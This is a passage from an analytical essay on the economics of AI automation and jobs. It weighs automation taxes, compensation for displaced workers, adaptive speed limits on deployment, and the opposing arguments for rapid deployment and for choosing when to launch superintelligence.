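In general, suppose each of N firms can save s by automating a task whose wage supported ℓ of demand, and the firms share the lost demand equally. A firm then gains s − ℓ/N from its own decision, while the firms together gain s − ℓ. The lost demand is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend in this market, and η is the share of the lost wage that a new job or benefits replace. The example sets λ to 1 and η to 0. A firm automates if N is greater than ℓ/s, which is 3.3 in the example. Three firms would therefore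 all keep their workers, because each would lose 3.3 in sales to save 3, but four would all automate. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would not automate. Competition therefore makes the damage worse in this model, although people usually expect it to make firms serve the public better.

An automation tax corrects the incentive if it equals the loss a firm imposes on the other firms, which is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 9 in the example. Automating would then give the firm a net loss of 7 (3 − 1 − 9 = −7), the same as the net loss to the whole group, so the firm keeps the worker.

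These numbers make automation look worse than it would usually be. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use milder ones for illustration: AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the market, and other sources replace 30% of lost wages. On a wage of 10, automating a task then saves 7 and destroys only 3.5 of demand, so the firms usually gain as a group. But firms also have to pay to fit AI into their work, and that cost rises as they reach harder tasks, so the problem is confined to tasks that are expensive to hand over. The ten firms gain as a group from automating any task that costs less than 3.5 to hand over, but each firm acting alone will automate tasks that cost up to 6.65. The right tax, 3.15 per automated task, would lower that limit to 3.5. With these values, firms automate nearly twice as much as they should, and the tax slows automation without stopping it.

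### Six remedies compared

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare the automation tax with five alternatives. The results below are for the original example, in which each automated task saves 3 and destroys 10 of demand.

| Remedy | What it does | Does a firm still gain by automating? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | If it restores half the lost income, each task destroys 5 of demand and the firms together lose 2 | Yes, 2.5 |
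| Universal basic income | Raises every firm's sales by the same amount, whether or not it automates | Yes, 2 |
| Tax on profits (at 50%) | Takes half of whatever the firm gains | Yes, 1 |
| Profit-sharing with workers | Returns some of the lost spending to the market | Yes, unless workers receive about three quarters of profits |
| Bargaining | A pact among all ten firms would avoid the loss, but any member can break it | Yes, 2 for breaking the pact |
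| Automation tax (of 9) | Charges the firm for its rivals' lost sales | No, it loses 7 |

A basic income or a tax on profits changes how much money firms and workers have, but not whether automating is more profitable, so firms automate just as much. Retraining and profit-sharing reduce the harm without removing it. No firm would share profits voluntarily to protect its sales, because at most ten cents of each dollar it gave its workers would come back to it. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers leaves out the rival firms that lose sales. A pact among firms to limit automation would be hard to police, since they cannot see how far their rivals have automated, and a firm that has broken the pact cannot easily rehire the people it dismissed.

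The comparison covers only whether a policy removes this one externality. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that a full assessment would also count administrative costs, effects on the labour market and political feasibility. A basic income could help displaced workers a great deal without changing firms' incentives. The basic income they model goes to everyone. Payments only to people who had lost their jobs would replace some of their wages, and so would work like retraining in the table.

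Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would spend the revenue from the automation tax on displaced workers. They think the best use is probably a mix of short-term payments and longer-term retraining. As more of these workers found jobs at similar pay, each layoff would reduce demand by less, and the tax could fall.

Better AI does not solve the problem in this model. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm also hopes to take market share from its rivals by automating. When all firms automate, these gains in market share cancel out, but the jobs are still lost. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that the extra output lowers prices, which lets people buy more with the same money. Their calculation leaves this benefit out, and they do not claim that more productive AI makes society worse off overall.

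### Does the spending really disappear?

The argument from lost demand depends on the money once paid in wages leaving the market. When a firm in the example replaces a worker, it no longer pays 10 in wages. Instead, 7 goes to an AI supplier and 3 to the firm's owners. In the basic model, neither the supplier nor the owners spend any of it in that market.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption for owners. If owners spent every extra dollar of profit on the ten firms' products, 3 of the lost spending would return and 7 would still be missing. With the milder numbers, where a task saves 7 and destroys 3.5, owners could make up the loss by spending half of what they saved in the same market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt they would, because owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do.

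Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not count what the AI supplier does with its revenue, although it pays engineers, builders and power companies, who also buy things. Nor do they count money that owners spend or invest in other markets. A restaurant chain may lose customers while a construction firm gains them, because the chain's owners have invested their profits in data centres. Across the whole economy, savings still become demand if someone borrows them to invest, and central banks can cut interest rates to encourage that. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single market understates the danger, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere, but owners and suppliers can spend everywhere too. Total demand falls when new spending is too small or comes too late, which is more likely after a sudden wave of layoffs than during decades of steady automation.

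Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models how automation could feed on itself. As firms replace workers, wages make up a smaller share of income and people buy less. This squeezes profits, so firms replace more workers to cut costs. But AI also creates new tasks for people, such as checking its output. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, workers' share of income holds steady or rises. If they appear more slowly but AI improves slowly enough, the share falls and then settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the share keeps falling towards zero unless governments intervene. Chen thinks office workers' jobs matter especially, because the best-paid fifth of Americans do an estimated 47–65% of consumer spending and their work is the most exposed to AI.

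Chen rightly calls this a stress test rather than a forecast. The collapse is hard to reconcile with another of Chen's assumptions, that firms will eventually hand over only about half of all tasks to AI, since people would presumably still earn wages for the other half. Firms that cannot sell what they make may also delay buying AI systems, as they do with other equipment in a recession, which would weaken the spiral.

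The lost-demand argument would reverse if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, because each layoff would eventually add to demand. A firm would receive only a tenth of that benefit, so firms would automate too slowly and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because people who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting drops in earnings. They also accept that the loss of demand may so far be too small to detect. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since economists would normally expect cheaper production to raise profits. How many jobs AI has replaced is a separate question that needs employment data.

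### Paying workers instead of slowing down

If displaced workers run short of money for some years, a government could give them money instead of slowing automation. Lehr and Restrepo, and Beraja and Zorzi, accept that this would be better than delay if the government could get the right amount to the right people. Firms could then automate as fast as they liked, and workers' slow adjustment would no longer justify a tax on automation.

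It is hard to direct compensation to the workers who lose their jobs to automation. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, requires officials to certify that trade was the cause. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar of pay workers lost to trade, payments from the programme rose by less than one cent. It would be at least as hard to tell whether an insurance clerk lost her job to AI, a merger or a bad year. An automation tax supports wages in the affected jobs without anyone having to identify the workers.

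Beraja and Zorzi also calculate the cost of replacing the tax with wage supplements. The average displaced worker would need $19,116, for a total of about $1.1 trillion, which is some forty times what the trade programme would spend at its 2022 level. This comparison makes the supplements look worse than they are, because the $1.1 trillion would pass from some people to others. The economy would lose only the output that higher taxes discouraged people from producing, whereas delaying automation gives up some output directly.

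A government could make the general safety net more generous, which requires no proof of why someone lost their job. In Lehr and Restrepo's calculations this adds little, because automation disrupted a minority of workers and most of the extra money would go to other people. Their best policy raises the tax rate on income by only about one percentage point. That result comes from the automation of routine jobs, and broader automation would change it. If AI displaced half of all workers, half the money from an equal payment to every worker would go to those displaced. The case for transfers over delay therefore gets stronger as automation spreads to more jobs, provided that governments can raise the money.

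### If there is no other job to move to

Workers in the adjustment models always have somewhere to go. Full automation would take that away.

If displaced workers cannot retrain for better-paid work, Beraja and Zorzi's reason for a tax disappears. A driver who will never earn more than he does now has no higher future income to borrow against, so it no longer matters that the bank refuses him a loan. He is much worse off than a driver who can retrain, but his problem is poverty, which slower automation would only postpone. Lehr and Restrepo's tax fades away because workers gradually leave the disrupted jobs. If they could not leave, the tax would become permanent support for people whom machines could replace. The lost-demand model also implies a large and lasting tax, since nothing would replace displaced workers' wages unless the government did.

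*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the approach to full automation by dividing all work into very small tasks and ranking them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines take over harder tasks. This lowers wages by pushing people into the tasks that remain, but investment in machines raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually pass it, and wages collapse to what a machine would earn for doing the same job. In a simulation where machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little at first and collapse before the 20 years are over. In one where it takes five years, they collapse after about three.

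Korinek and Suh then suppose that a government wants wages to grow as fast as possible and can forbid the automation of tasks that machines are able to do. In the 20-year scenario, it forbids nothing for the first 14 years, because until then automation is raising wages. After that it restricts automation, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually approaches 100% of what the economy could have produced.

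Even under this policy, automation could be far faster than any country has experienced. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formula implies that wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1% in their business-as-usual scenario, which resembles the past century. The model leaves out the difficulty of changing jobs, so a government that cared about both wages and adjustment would probably choose a slower pace.

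The lost output matters more the longer the limits on automation last. Suppose they eventually hold output, and therefore everyone's combined income, to 5% of what the economy could produce. If the government lifted the limits and collected 5% of the larger output in tax, it could pay people as much in total as they had been earning, without requiring them to work. On these figures, permanent limits are a very expensive way to support workers, unless people value having a job for reasons other than pay.

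However, workers might find it hard to get such a tax passed after full automation. Striking would give them no leverage once employers no longer needed their labour, and people who owned no machines would depend on voters and governments to continue the payments. Even a temporary slowdown could be valuable if workers used the time to secure a share in the machines, or a legal right to part of the machines' output, while employers still needed their labour.

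## The case for slower deployment when effects are unknown and hard to reverse

The arguments about workers' adjustment and lost demand depend on economists knowing roughly what automation will do. There is also a case for going slowly because nobody knows. If replacing workers on a large scale might turn out badly and be impossible to reverse, a society can gain by moving slowly enough to learn the effects first. This is true whether or not the public has consented, because even a country that had voted four to one for full automation would not know the effects in advance. A gradual start would let it stop if they were bad.

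### The value of waiting

Economists developed this reasoning in the 1970s, mostly for decisions about land. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming. It knows what the crops will be worth, but not whether the forest contains a plant that could become a valuable medicine. If it waits, it can still clear the forest later, but it cannot undo the clearing. The value of the information it gains by putting off an irreversible commitment is called quasi-option value (OECD, *Quasi-option value*). Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of going ahead, and that immediate development can still be the right choice.

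The same reasoning applies to a labour-replacing system. Suppose there are two periods of a few years each, and gains in both count equally. Full deployment is worth +10 to society in each period if the technology is good and −20 if it is bad. The technology has a 70% chance of being good, and nobody can undo the deployment. Immediate full deployment then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 per period, or 2 in total, which seems a good reason to go ahead.

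Suppose waiting one period will reveal whether the technology is good. A society that waits gets nothing in the first period and deploys in the second only if the technology is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The quasi-option value is 7 − 2 = 5.

If deployment is the only way to learn whether the technology is good, a society that waits knows no more in the second period, and waiting is worth only 1. But it could start with a pilot at 10% of full scale, which is worth 0.1 in the first period. If the pilot reveals whether the technology is good, society can expect to gain 7 in the second period from extending a good technology and to lose 0.6 from being stuck with a small amount of a bad one, for a total of 6.5 over both periods.

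If deployment reveals its effects and society can undo it, deploying fully at once is worth 1 in the first period and 7 in the second, for a total of 8.

| Situation | Deploy fully at once | Start with a 10% pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, and time reveals the truth | 2 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Irreversible, and only deployment reveals the truth | 2 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Irreversible, and the truth emerges too late to use | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
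| Reversible, and deployment reveals the truth | 8 | 7.1 | 1 |

A slower start is better only when deployment is hard to reverse and useful evidence arrives in time. If the evidence comes too late, society loses benefits during the delay and learns nothing from it. If deployment is easy to reverse, society can deploy the technology to everyone and withdraw it if it fails.

Waiting can be better even if deployment is partly reversible. Suppose the passage of time shows whether the technology is good or bad, and a government that has deployed a bad one can then prevent part of the harm in the second period. Waiting is still better unless the government can prevent more than five sixths of that harm. The example also exaggerates the loss from delay, because waiting takes up one of only two periods. Over ten periods, waiting for one would be worth 63, compared with 10 for deploying irreversibly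 at once.

### Learning by waiting and learning by deploying

Fisher and Hanemann use oil and medicinal plants to illustrate the two ways of learning. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, so it must do some development to learn whether development is worthwhile. A biologist can study the plants in a forest without anyone cutting the forest down. Which case applies and how much development it takes to learn something useful are both factual questions.

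In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose industries can each switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the possible harms include mass unemployment. If the disaster comes, some industries that have switched cannot switch back. They assume that each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely, however many industries have adopted the technology. The best policy in the model is therefore to begin with the industries where the harm would be smallest and add others as confidence grows, slowly at first and then faster.

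For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman put the chance of a disaster at 20% and assume that half of the industries using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster. A better technology should be adopted more slowly because it can do more harm, and because most of the benefits lie far in the future when output is growing fast, so a short delay loses little. Firms would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the harm.

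These periods are so long partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume very large harms, worth one to five times the output of the industry using the technology. If the harm is smaller than the output, faster improvement instead becomes a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. They add that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. Lost wages alone would rarely exceed the output of the industry that stopped paying them. So for someone worried only about lost pay, the model supports starting gradually but not taking half a century to adopt.

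The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, thinks some effects of AI can be learned only by deploying it. A laboratory can test what a system does, but not how millions of people will change their behaviour in response. He gives schools as an example. AI that writes essays might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but it might also teach them better in the long run, and a short test could miss that benefit.

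In Gans's model, deploying AI quickly is better if people learn about harm only by using it and can stop using it. This can hold even if society expects to lose at first. If the chance of a bad technology in the worked example rises from 30% to 40%, deploying reversibly at once has an expected loss of 2 in the first period but an expected gain of 6 in the second, when society keeps the technology only if it is good. Deployment remains worthwhile until the chance of a bad outcome reaches one in two, compared with one in three if there were no learning.

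Irreversible deployment is harder to judge. In Gans's model, a society that expects the technology to be good should slow down, while one that expects it to be bad may still want to deploy a little in order to learn. The case for a pilot then depends heavily on how much it teaches. Gans assumes that the chance of detecting harm is proportional to the scale of deployment, so a 10% pilot of a bad technology reveals the harm only one time in ten. The other nine times, society sees no harm, becomes more confident, and deploys fully. On this assumption, the value of the pilot in the worked example falls from 6.5 to 1.64. The best first step is to deploy at about 58% of full scale, which is worth about 3. That is slower than full deployment, but much faster than most people who ask for a pilot have in mind.

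A well-designed trial could do better than this, because researchers would be looking for harm. A government could allow robotaxis in randomly chosen cities and compare drivers' earnings there with earnings elsewhere. Gans accepts in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) that AI's unintended effects are likely to be hard to reverse, and he recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in development.

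### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning and add a firm that is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or because it bears less than its share of the harm. In each period, the firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator, who wants what is best for society.

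Suppose the firm in the worked example bears only half of the harm, so that a bad technology costs it 10 per period. Deploying at once is then worth 8 to the firm, and waiting until the effects are known is worth 7. The firm therefore deploys at once, although society would be better off by 5 if it waited.

The regulator could respond with taxes, caps or both. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator uses the evidence it has to work out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the firm to go further. Below the limit, the firm chooses how much to deploy and pays no tax. For example, a regulator might allow one taxi in ten to be driverless this year, and raise the limit next year if displaced drivers were finding work. If they weren't, the limit would stay the same, but the drivers wouldn't get their jobs back, because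 the model assumes that deployment can't be reduced.

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by how well society does in the worst case, because the regulator does not know what the firm has learned privately or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. Their first theorem shows that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. Under the limit, society does at least as well as if the regulator had set the pace itself. If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, the outcome is the one the regulator would have chosen. If the firm goes slower, it may have found something worrying. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society, anything that makes it slow down is a good reason for society to slow down too.

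Their second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. Of the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is then the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace later, whatever happened in the meantime. The regulator therefore does not need to commit to it in advance. This is an advantage over a fixed timetable for automation, which helps workers prepare only if they believe the government will keep to it. But the theorem assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same. A new government that cared more about the firm's profits could still lift the limit.

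Neither theorem provides a number for the cap, which depends on how likely and how large the harm is. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not argue for an immediate halt, and they think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. They leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Public consent could therefore settle how fast to go, but the reason for having a limit would be the same if a regulator set it without consulting the public.

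### Can employers hire the workers back?

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counts a social change as practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Some firms that replaced workers with AI have reversed course. The payments company Klarna resumed recruiting human customer service staff in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too much on a chatbot. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because its AI quality-control tools had disappointed. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*, reports both cases and says it is hard to know how common such reversals are.

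One survey found an implausibly high share of workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. SHL, a company that sells employment tests, put the share at 16% of 2,036 American and British workers, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Across both workforces, that would be around 30 million people, whereas Bussewitz writes that AI-related cuts are affecting tens of thousands.

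An employer can refill a job it cut by mistake without repairing the harm to the worker it dismissed, who may not get the job back or may get it on worse terms. Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* that, according to the research firm Forrester, 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects them to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, offshore or at lower wages.

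A bigger problem is that Klarna and Ford changed course because the AI did not do the job well enough. The worry behind a speed limit is that AI will do the job well and society will suffer anyway, for instance through lasting unemployment. Employers would have no commercial reason to hire people back, so a government would have to force them to. How hard that would be depends on what had been lost.

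Lost skills can often be replaced, but some take much longer than others. A city could train new taxi drivers in months. Ford needed people with decades of experience, and it could find them because some had not yet retired. If manufacturers stopped hiring junior engineers for twenty years, there would be few experienced engineers left to hire, and training new ones would take most of a career.

Teams are harder to restore than individual skills. The staff of an experienced claims department know which documents to distrust and which colleague to ask about an odd case, and much of this is not written down. Rehiring half of them would not bring all of that knowledge back. The firm would also have rebuilt its data and procedures around the AI system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), by the venture investor Gaurav Tewari, models a firm deciding whether to adopt AI and treats that cost as unrecoverable.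 It shows that rapid progress can lead a firm to put off full deployment, since a system it installs now may soon be out of date. So firms have some reason of their own to go slowly, but that reason is the risk of being stuck with an old system and does not include what their workers would lose.

The loss of workers' bargaining power is probably the hardest effect to reverse. Drivers can strike to defend their jobs while they still carry most of a city's passengers, but a strike would not win those jobs back once robotaxis carry nearly everyone.

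Replacement therefore becomes harder to reverse as it spreads. A government could probably undo most of the harm from replacing a tenth of a city's drivers. It is much less likely to be able to undo five sixths of the harm from replacing most of a country's workers. This supports limiting how fast firms scale up, but gives little reason to ban early, small deployments.

### Would the evidence come in time?

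Without real deployment, it is hard to assess whether AI will replace workers at all, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of an argument by Gans that the journal published. But even a successful pilot may reveal little about whether full deployment would go well. If one city switches to robotaxis, its drivers can look for work in the next city or deliver parcels, but they could do neither if every city switched and parcel vans went driverless too.

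Gans also doubts that a government could learn from laboratories or markets how to prevent AI from concentrating economic and political power. He suggests tackling unequal power directly through institutions. If he is right, a pilot is unlikely to reveal a concentration of power, the loss that is hardest to reverse. The chance to learn more would then be no reason to slow deployment over this risk, and a society would have to decide based on its best guess of the odds.

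This is too pessimistic if deployment happens in many steps. Bargaining power takes time to disappear, and some signs of its loss can be measured, such as falling pay among staff who keep their jobs. A regulator could let firms automate 30% of an occupation, then check pay before allowing 60%. It would learn more than it could from one small pilot, and many of the workers would still be there. This works only if wages respond within a year or two. If employers hold down pay gradually over a decade, the regulator will see the effect too late unless it moves very slowly.

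For a delay to help much, someone also has to use the time. Gan (2026) makes this point about research into preventing AI catastrophes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A short delay adds a lot of safety if the research is productive, but the same protection can take years if it is not. A delay in replacing workers would similarly achieve little if nobody collected data on what happened to the workers already displaced.

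Winter and Bullock think governments can keep their options open without slowing AI. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), they propose that governments spend almost without limit on expert staff, access to information and flexible legal powers, so that they can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They are mainly concerned with public safety and national security, but a labour ministry could prepare in the same way, and a regulator would need much of the same information to limit the pace of deployment. Preparation alone would be enough if the harm could still be repaired once it was visible, but not if firms had replaced most of an occupation before the ministry could measure the effect, because it would then be too late to protect most of those workers.

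## The case for rapid deployment

In *Life after work*, the founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), agree with many of their critics that full automation would be terrible for wages. They expect pay to collapse, possibly below what it costs to stay alive. They still want full automation as soon as possible because they think most people would end up far richer than they are now. If they are right, a slowdown would delay those gains for the workers it was meant to protect.

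### Getting richer without wages

Besides wages, people receive rent, returns on savings, and government payments such as pensions. A retired taxi driver who owns a house and draws a pension loses nothing when drivers' wages fall, and gains from cheaper fares. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to put nearly everyone in that position. Machines would make what people used to make, and output would multiply because firms can copy software and build robots much faster than a population can grow. Somebody has to receive the income from that output. Most families own some assets, such as a home or retirement savings, which would earn much more in a richer economy. Governments would tax part of the rest and pay it to people who owned little.

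Wages might even rise at first. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that workers' share of total income in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages. If so, technology that reduced this share in a competitive economy would raise pay, because workers would get a smaller share of a much larger total. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages also rise for a time before they collapse. Supporters of rapid deployment can therefore argue that workers would gain from higher pay in the early years and from other income later.

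### Where the $150,000 comes from

Barnett and colleagues say full automation could raise output tenfold, an estimate they call very conservative. If American tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the government could close the funding gap in Social Security (the public pension system), lower the retirement age to 18, and pay adults an average of more than $150,000 a year.

They do not show their working, but it is easy to reconstruct. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the pensions would cost about $40 trillion a year, more than the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces today. Federal revenue is a little over $5 trillion, so a tenfold rise would bring it to a little over $50 trillion. The government could then fund the pensions with about three quarters of its revenue.

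Barnett and colleagues assume the tenfold figure. They support it by describing trillions of digital workers and robots, but they don't model how quickly anyone could build or power them. Dorrell writes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that some AI optimists expect growth of 20–30% a year. At that rate, output would grow tenfold in 9 to 13 years, compared with 116 years at 2%. Even on these forecasts, a driver who lost his job at the start of the boom would wait about a decade for the full $150,000.

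Tax revenue would also probably not rise in proportion to output. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment provided just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. These taxes would mostly disappear along with wages. If the remaining American taxes grew tenfold, total revenue would be only about 3.3 times what it is now. That would be enough for about $60,000 per adult if the government spent nothing on anything else.

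But income from capital would grow faster than output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers receive about 60% of American output, which leaves about 40% for owners. If owners received nearly all of an output ten times as large, their income would be 25 times today's. Suppose, generously, that all revenue not raised from employment comes from taxes on capital. Total revenue would then rise about eightfold at unchanged tax rates, close to what Barnett and colleagues assume. Losing payroll taxes would therefore not bankrupt a government that could keep taxing capital at today's rates.

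Those taxes could be hard to collect, since owners can move capital abroad. Dorrell also describes a study of British households in which International Monetary Fund researchers found that a 15% tax on capital income would reduce household income by more than twice the revenue it raised. Such a tax would slow the growth that was supposed to provide the money.

The $150,000 is also an average, and the people most at risk are those with the fewest assets. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by about 18%, yet low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than before because they still live on wages and own almost nothing that gains in value. Barnett and colleagues accept that such people could "perhaps even starve" after full automation, but consider the risk quite small, "at least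 for citizens of high-income democracies". Their argument therefore depends entirely on transfers when applied to anyone without savings.

### Pensioners, children and Qatari citizens

Barnett and colleagues have a historical reason to expect large transfers. Public social spending, which includes pensions, healthcare and unemployment insurance, has grown in developed countries from single-digit percentages of output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now. Richer countries spend more on people who find it hard to work, such as the elderly and disabled. The share would not have to keep rising for transfers to be large, because 20% of an economy that had grown tenfold is twice what the country produces today. This is the best evidence they offer, although all of it comes from a period when governments needed most of their citizens to work.

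Barnett and colleagues also compare the end of work with the end of child labour. Farming families once put children as young as five to work because they could not afford to do otherwise. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments built schools and outlawed child labour. Barnett and colleagues think future societies may see adult labour as equally unnecessary, or even inhumane.

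The history of child labour is less encouraging than advocates of rapid deployment suggest. Early factories employed large numbers of children, and in Britain it took decades of campaigning and several acts of parliament to get them out. Children could also afford to stop working because their parents earned more. After full automation, adults would have no working parents to support them, so they would need either their own assets or a government willing to support them.

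Barnett and colleagues' third comparison is with Qatar. Migrants make up roughly 94% of its workforce, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who have a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month and can retire as early as 50. After full automation, Barnett and colleagues suggest, all of humanity could live like Qatari citizens, with AI doing the migrants' work. Qatar does show that people can live well while others do most of the work. But much of its wealth comes from natural gas, which the state owns, and the state shares the proceeds among a few hundred thousand citizens. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a government would have to tax them or buy a stake before it could share their profits.

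### What a year's delay would cost

If output eventually levelled off at ten times its present size, delaying that growth by a year would cost nine years' worth of today's output, because every stage would arrive a year late. For the United States, that is about $270 trillion. The loss in wellbeing would be smaller than this suggests, since an extra thousand dollars means less to a family that is ten times richer. The estimate also depends heavily on the tenfold assumption, and the loss from slower progress is far smaller in Lehr and Restrepo's model of ordinary automation.

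Many supporters of rapid deployment care more about the lives lost to delay than about the lost output. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) calls full automation desirable as well as inevitable, partly because it could produce cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, has developed this argument furthest. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

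Slower automation would cause only some of these deaths, since a cap on driverless taxis, for example, would not delay any cures. Mechanize's founders could reply that medicine needs a lot of ordinary work as well as brilliant research. In their launch statement, which appears in TheZvi's *You Better Mechanize*, they bet that most of AI's value will come from automating everyday labour and not from "geniuses in a data center". A new drug needs laboratory technicians, factory staff and people to run the trials, and a shortage of any of them can hold it up. This is a fair point about medical work, but not an argument against slowing the automation of taxis or call centres. Some delays would also remain however many workers were available. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly reduce deaths, since new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then take more time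 to reach most of the world.

### How the chance of catastrophe changes the answer

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, he assumes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and could expect to live about 1,400 more years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

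These figures are so high because the only alternative considered is never launching. But a society can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose eight billion people are alive and 62 million die each year until the launch. A successful launch saves everyone still alive, and a failed one kills them all. The table compares launching now with launching a year later.

| Risk if launched now | Risk after a year | Expected survivors, launching now | Expected survivors, launching after a year | Better choice |
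|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 6.40 billion | 6.51 billion | Wait: 109 million more survive |
| 20% | 19.8% | 6.40 billion | 6.37 billion | Launch: 34 million more survive |
| 2% | 1.8% | 7.84 billion | 7.80 billion | Launch: 45 million more survive |

When the risk is 20%, waiting a year saves lives if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Two people who agree about the value of life can therefore disagree about delay if only one of them expects safety research to progress quickly.

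The fuller model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best length of delay. If risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in its table of waiting times is about eight months for an initial risk of 20%, 9.4 years for 50%, and zero for 5%. Long delays make sense only when safety research makes moderate progress. If it achieves almost nothing, there is usually little point in waiting, and if it succeeds quickly, the wait can be short.

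The model overstates the harm of waiting. It turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant one-in-forty chance of dying each year, but 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or about one in 130. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, but probably nowhere near one in forty during the next decade. With a death rate of 0.8–1% a year, Bostrom's method gives a best delay of roughly nine to eleven years for a 20% risk, instead of eight months. For a 5% risk, it would still be best to launch at once.

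The answer also changes if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that each second's delay in settling our galactic supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 calculation favours speed because it counts only people already alive. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he would not argue that counting only these people is the correct view or the one he holds overall.

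Someone who cares mainly about future generations could still oppose delay if it left humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligence might protect against. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined, and to increase it if AI is less dangerous.

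Bostrom's model supports fast development more than fast deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to test. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a badly designed pause could do harm, including by becoming a permanent ban, and says his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

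None of this applies directly to a robotaxi, which could put drivers out of work but not wipe out humanity. It matters to the automation of ordinary jobs only if automating them brings superintelligence closer. According to TheZvi, Mechanize's founders did not expect superintelligence until about 2045 when they gave their view in 2025. TheZvi thinks it could come much sooner, and that training AI to do whole jobs would then speed it up. If the founders are right, they can automate offices for years without adding much to the danger, but if TheZvi is right, the gains come with some of the risk in Bostrom's calculation.

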